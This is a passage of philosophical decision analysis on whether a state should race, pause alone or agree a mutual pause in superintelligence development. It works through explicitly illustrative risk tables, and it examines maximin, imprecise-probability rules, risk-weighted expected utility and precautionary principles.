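Forecasters could partly address this by asking each person for two estimates, one for a race and one for a pause, and reporting the difference. Grace and colleagues came closest to this. They asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming every project sped up or slowed down equally. About 35 per cent chose a slower speed, 38 per cent a faster one and 27 per cent the current one.

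## Choosing between racing and pausing when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody can fill in the AI policy table with reliable figures, but filling it with invented ones can show which figures the choice depends on. The illustrative figures below cover roughly the next twenty years, leave out war for now, and assume that no state suffers both disasters.

| Policy | Extinction | Domination by the rival | Either disaster |
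|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Unilateral pause | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Mutual pause | 3% | 10% | 13% |

The figures for a unilateral pause are based on two assumptions. The first is that pausing makes extinction somewhat less likely, because one fewer project is rushing and the rival has fewer ideas to copy. The second is that pausing makes it much easier for the rival to get ahead.

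Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, which minimizes the chance of any disaster, favours racing because the chance is 25 per cent in a race and 50 per cent after a unilateral pause. The principle would favour racing even without these figures, because both of the rankings it needs hold here: extinction in a race is less likely than domination after a unilateral pause, and domination in a race is no more likely than extinction after a unilateral pause.

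Comparing expected losses can give the opposite answer. A unilateral pause lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and raises the risk of domination by 30, so it has the lower expected loss only if extinction is more than six times as bad as domination. There are arguments for putting this severity ratio near 1 and for putting it near 1,000, so people who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about the pause.

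They should agree that a mutual pause is better than racing, because it cuts the risk of extinction by 12 points and leaves the risk of domination unchanged. This holds at any severity ratio and under Kavka's principle. It is unclear whether a state can get a mutual pause. Suppose it agrees to one, but the rival may secretly keep building, which would leave the state no better off than if it had paused alone. If the rival has an even chance of complying, the agreement carries a 6.5 per cent risk of extinction and a 25 per cent risk of domination, and it beats racing if extinction is more than about 1.8 times as bad as domination. If the chance of compliance is only one in five, the break-even ratio is 3.75. Kavka's principle favours the agreement only if the rival is more than about 68 per cent likely to comply.

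### Does a unilateral pause lower the risk of extinction at all?

The break-even ratio is the rise in the risk of domination divided by the fall in the risk of extinction. Here is what happens to it when only the risk of extinction under a unilateral pause changes:

| Extinction under a unilateral pause | Compared with racing | The pause is better if extinction is worse than domination by a factor of more than |
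|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points lower | 3 |
| 10% | 5 points lower | 6 |
| 14% | 1 point lower | 30 |
| 15% | No difference | No ratio is high enough |
| 18% | 3 points higher | No ratio is high enough |

If pausing doesn't change the risk of extinction, it only adds to the risk of domination, and it can't be justified however much worse extinction would be than domination. If racing lowers the risk of extinction because the state is more careful than its rival, then racing reduces both risks.

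The overall level of danger matters much less than how far the pause reduces it. Adding 20 points to both extinction figures, so that racing carries a 35 per cent risk and the pause a 30 per cent risk, leaves the break-even ratio at six because the pause still removes five points of risk. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and still agree about the pause. Dividing both original figures by ten raises the ratio to 60, because the pause then removes only half a point.

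For people who think extinction is vastly worse than domination, the choice depends almost entirely on whether a pause raises or lowers the risk of extinction. At a severity ratio of 1,000, a pause that raises the risk of domination by 30 points is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.03 points, but it is a mistake if it raises that risk at all. Someone whose ratio is 2 doesn't need to know which way the risk moves, because the pause would have to lower it by more than 15 points, and racing carries only a 15-point risk of extinction to begin with.

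### A middle course, and the risk of war

Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option to their model of racing and pausing, in which a state keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety. They expect this to be the best choice in some specific circumstances. The illustrative table shows how that could happen if slowing down without stopping carries a 12 per cent risk of extinction and a 15 per cent risk of domination. Slowing down then beats racing if extinction is more than about 1.7 times as bad as domination, and a unilateral pause beats slowing down only if extinction is more than 12.5 times as bad. Someone who considers extinction 8 times as bad as domination would choose the pause over the race if those were the only options, but would prefer slowing down to either.

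The risk of war is harder to include in the comparison because racing and pausing could each make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A weaker state that was falling behind might even let AI decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of that decision, is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks could also lead a state to enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they would have no reason to start a war over it.

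Suppose war is five times as bad as domination. If racing makes war 3 percentage points more likely than a unilateral pause does, the break-even ratio for the pause falls from 6 to 3. If the pause makes war 3 points more likely, perhaps because the rival grows bolder over Taiwan, the ratio rises to 9. But the answer from Kavka's principle would change only if racing made war more than 25 points more likely than pausing does.

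A mutual pause might now be worse than racing in at least one column, because a dispute over cheating could lead to fighting. But it reduces the risk of extinction so much that someone with a severity ratio of 6 would still prefer it unless it raised the risk of war by more than about 14 percentage points.

McMahan faced a similar complication with conventional war, which he left out of his main comparison. He thought other benefits of disarming, such as less nuclear waste and fewer nuclear accidents, would partly offset any rise in the risk of such a war. Leaving out minor outcomes is reasonable, but a great-power war over AI would not be minor, so an official has to estimate at least which policy makes it more likely.

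### Maximin and ranges of probabilities

Maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't favor any of the three policies, because extinction is possible under all of them. The same holds if domination is considered worse than extinction, since domination is also possible under all three. None of these policies removes the worst outcome in the way that disarming nearly removed the risk of a two-sided nuclear war.

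John Rawls, the best-known philosophical defender of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, thought it suited only unusual situations. In these, the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner later based a precautionary principle for environmental policy on these conditions. The choice between racing and pausing fits the second condition, caring little about gains above the minimum, badly. A state that pauses alone is not guaranteed an acceptable outcome, and it gives up protection against domination, which it values highly.

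An official who can't settle on one probability may still be able to list several estimates she can't rule out. Suppose she has three. In each, the risk of domination is 10 per cent in a race and 40 per cent after a unilateral pause. Domination counts as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of 10.

| What she thinks might be true | Extinction: race | Extinction: unilateral pause | Expected loss: race | Expected loss: unilateral pause |
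|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is slightly less careful | 10% | 12% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Pausing helps a little | 15% | 10% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Racing is very dangerous | 25% | 15% | 2.6 | 1.9 |

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) describes two rules for such cases. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi championed, permits any policy that is best on at least one of the estimates. Here it permits both policies, because racing is best on the estimate where the rival is less careful and pausing is best on the other two. Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) selects the policy whose highest expected loss is lowest. Here that is pausing, with a highest expected loss of 1.9, compared with 2.6 for racing.

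Stewart also considers using the rules in turn, first discarding any policy that is not best on some estimate and then applying gamma-maximin to the rest. This again favours pausing. But suppose the official adds a fourth estimate, on which the rival is reckless and would probably finish first if she paused. On this estimate, the risk of extinction is 20 per cent if she races and 28 per cent if she pauses, and the expected losses are 2.1 and 3.2. The highest expected loss is now 3.2 for pausing and still 2.6 for racing, so gamma-maximin favours racing. The choice depends on whether she takes the fourth estimate seriously enough to include it, and the rule provides no way to decide that.

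A mutual pause has an expected loss of 0.4 on the original figures, which is lower than either alternative on all four estimates, so she doesn't need to know which estimate is right to choose it.

Paul Bartha and several co-authors have developed another approach, which is to avoid catastrophe first and consider expected value only afterwards. If extinction is the only catastrophe, this rule seems to favour a unilateral pause whenever pausing lowers the risk of extinction, even if the reduction is tiny and domination becomes nearly certain. If permanent domination is also a catastrophe, the rule needs a way to weigh the two, and simply adding their probabilities leads back to Kavka's principle.

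Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a more moderate kind of caution, which gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would but still counts the better ones. In one example, a cautious person squares the probability of success, so a 10 per cent chance of becoming a successful musician counts as only 1 per cent. In the first table, squaring the chance of avoiding extinction makes a 15 per cent risk of extinction count as about 28 per cent and a 10 per cent risk as 19 per cent. The break-even ratio for a unilateral pause then falls from 6 to about 4.6.

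Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. That seems a fair way to treat the billions of people whom an AI race would endanger, but it reduces the break-even ratio less than assuming that a pause lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points instead of 5. If a pause does not lower the risk of extinction at all, the rule favours racing however cautious people are, because pausing leaves the worst outcome just as likely and makes the second worst more likely. The rule also requires probabilities, so we can't use it when they are unknown.

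### Both sides can claim precaution

The best-known precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, points out that hardly any reasonable rule would demand full certainty before acting. He is more interested in stronger versions, which call for caution about an uncertain catastrophe even where an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would not.

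Supporters of a pause can argue from precaution that nobody can rule out superintelligence killing everyone, so nobody should build it until someone can. Supporters of racing can say that nobody can rule out a rival building it in secret, so a state must not fall behind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an argument for racing in which the rival switches on a well-behaved superintelligence and wins before anyone can respond. Bostrom could add that nobody can rule out superintelligence ending most disease, so delay would be reckless.

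Each argument rests on what would happen if one cell of the table came true. The Lowy Institute commentary describes states that would race even if a catastrophe were likely, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of their sovereignty as worse. Such states see racing as the precaution. A supporter of pausing might object that the burden of proof should fall on the developers, because developing AI is an activity and refraining from it is not. But defenders of nuclear deterrence also saw their weapons as protection against disaster, and a state can come under a rival's rule by failing to act.

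Precaution is a better argument for a mutual pause than for a unilateral one. If inspections work well enough, a mutual pause lowers the risk of extinction without making domination more likely than it would be in a race. The remaining objection is that the pause delays the benefits of superintelligence. That is a good reason to keep the pause short, but a weak reason to accept a 15 per cent risk of extinction instead of a 3 per cent one.

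### Precautionary rules and their conflicts

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary principles are incoherent when stated precisely. Stefánsson and Stewart have since proved stronger versions of his results.

Stefánsson notes that most defenders of precaution accept some extra risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. For example, AI research plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely, but most people support it because they expect it to reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses. To allow such trade-offs, a precautionary rule must ignore either small differences in the risk of catastrophe or any risk below some threshold. Stefánsson proves that each option conflicts with another plausible principle.

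Suppose a government ignores differences of less than 3 percentage points in the risk of extinction. A company proposes thirteen AI systems, the first of which carries a 3 per cent risk. Each later system adds 1 point of risk and enough benefits to make up for it. The government therefore prefers each system to the one before it, up to the thirteenth, which carries a 15 per cent risk. But the thirteenth is 12 points riskier than the first, so the government's rule requires it to prefer the first. These preferences violate transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. AI developers release a series of gradually improving models, so a regulator could easily face a sequence like this.

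Suppose instead that the government accepts any risk of extinction up to 5 per cent. Four unrelated projects each carry a 2 per cent risk, and each is worth approving on its own. Together they carry a risk of nearly 8 per cent, so the government must reject the combination. Stefánsson thinks a good rule for public policy should not have this result. A regulator using such a threshold could not judge applications as they arrived, and would have to consider at once everything that anyone might ever ask it to approve.

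This second conflict seems less damaging than the first. Risks from separate AI projects add up, so a government that cares about the total has good reason to reject a fifth project that resembles four it has approved. It could set a limit on total risk and divide it among developers, but it would then need to know how large each project's risk was, and nobody knows that.

The choice also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In the first table, a threshold of 12 per cent rules out racing and allows a unilateral pause, even if the pause makes domination almost certain. A threshold of 20 per cent allows both, and one of 5 per cent allows neither.

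One of Stewart's results bears directly on Kavka's principle. It concerns rules that always reject the policy more likely to lead to a catastrophe and treat two policies as equally acceptable if a catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose one policy carries a 15 per cent risk of extinction and a 10 per cent risk of domination, and another a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a 15 per cent risk of domination. If both outcomes count as catastrophes, such a rule treats the policies as equally acceptable, but anyone who thinks extinction is worse should prefer the second. Kavka could use the severity of the disasters to break ties, but the rule would still reject the second policy if its total risk were a tenth of a percentage point higher.

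In one of several replies defending precaution, Daniel Steel objected that Peterson's proof requires better ordinary outcomes to exactly offset some extra risk of catastrophe. People who can only sort evidence into "some" and "strong", and outcomes into "good" and "poor", cannot find that exact balance. Stefánsson answers that his own proof needs only cases in which the benefits at least make up for the extra risk, and that people can recognize some of these cases without measuring anything.

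Thomas Boyer-Kassem suggested that catastrophes and ordinary goods may have no common scale of value, so that no benefit could compensate for a greater risk of catastrophe. Stewart shows that the conflict remains even if many outcomes cannot be compared in value or likelihood, as long as there is one pair of options in which the much riskier one is acceptable. This is unsurprising, since the rule forbids what that example allows. Defenders can either hold that a substantially greater risk of catastrophe is never acceptable for any ordinary benefit, or give up the rule. Stefánsson calls a complete ban on such trade-offs too implausible to discuss seriously. That is fair for a ban covering every catastrophe and every small risk, but many people would accept a ban on sizeable risks of human extinction.

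Steel takes the results as a list of the standard principles that a defender of precaution must reject. Others use the precautionary principle to guide how people frame a decision or what they should believe, and the proofs don't apply to either use. Another reply is to use the principle only when nobody can even rank the likelihoods. Stefánsson grants that his results don't cover such cases but thinks they almost never occur.

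These proofs mainly concern trading the risk of a catastrophe against ordinary goods, which is their most important limit when applied to AI. Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's formulation overlooked choices with several possible catastrophes, and Stefánsson accepts that his own version applies only where each option has one. A state choosing between racing and pausing on its own may face two, extinction and permanent domination. The proofs are therefore a stronger objection to giving up medical AI to avoid a small risk of catastrophe than to accepting a greater risk of domination to avoid extinction.

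### What to do with an unknown probability

In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson suggests that the right response to a risk may depend on whether people know its probability, can only compare it with other risks, or know only that it exists. The AI table probably contains more than one of these kinds of risk. People can say with some confidence that a unilateral pause makes domination more likely, but not whether it makes extinction less likely.

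Some people leave out a probability when it is doubtful, which treats an unknown risk as if it were zero. An official who drops the extinction column because nobody can estimate it will compare a 10 per cent risk of domination from racing with 40 per cent from pausing alone, and choose to race. A colleague who drops the domination column for the same reason will choose to pause. Treating the unknown risk as decisive is no better, because it would justify any sacrifice to avoid extinction or any gamble to avoid defeat.

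Splitting the probability evenly among the outcomes doesn't help either. If extinction, domination and a safe outcome each get a one in three chance under every policy, all the policies rank equally. This ignores what people do know, such as that a state which stops building AI is easier to overtake than one which continues.

Rankings preserve that knowledge, but they may not be enough to decide. Suppose everyone agrees that a unilateral pause makes extinction less likely and domination more likely. If the pause lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and raises the risk of domination by 5, it is worthwhile as long as extinction is more than half as bad as domination. But if the changes are 1 point and 30 points, extinction must be more than 30 times as bad for the pause to be worthwhile. McMahan and Kavka faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, and each had to judge how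 large the changes in risk were, as well as their direction.

Break-even values make those judgements easier to examine, because they show what a person must believe to favour a policy. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state whose equal rival is racing should pause alone if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than 8.9 times the value of victory. That threshold falls to about 5.9 times if the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of victory. Someone who rejects a unilateral pause can then say whether she disputes the harm, the value of second place or the model's generous assumption that a pausing state might still win.

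An official can use the illustrative table in the same way. If she thinks extinction is at least 50 times as bad as domination, she needs to know whether pausing alone would lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points, assuming it would raise the risk of domination by 30 points. She doesn't need to know whether the risk of extinction in a race is 5 per cent or 25. If she cannot tell whether pausing alone would raise or lower the risk of extinction, the greater risk of domination is a reason not to pause alone, but not a reason to refuse a mutual pause that inspectors can verify.
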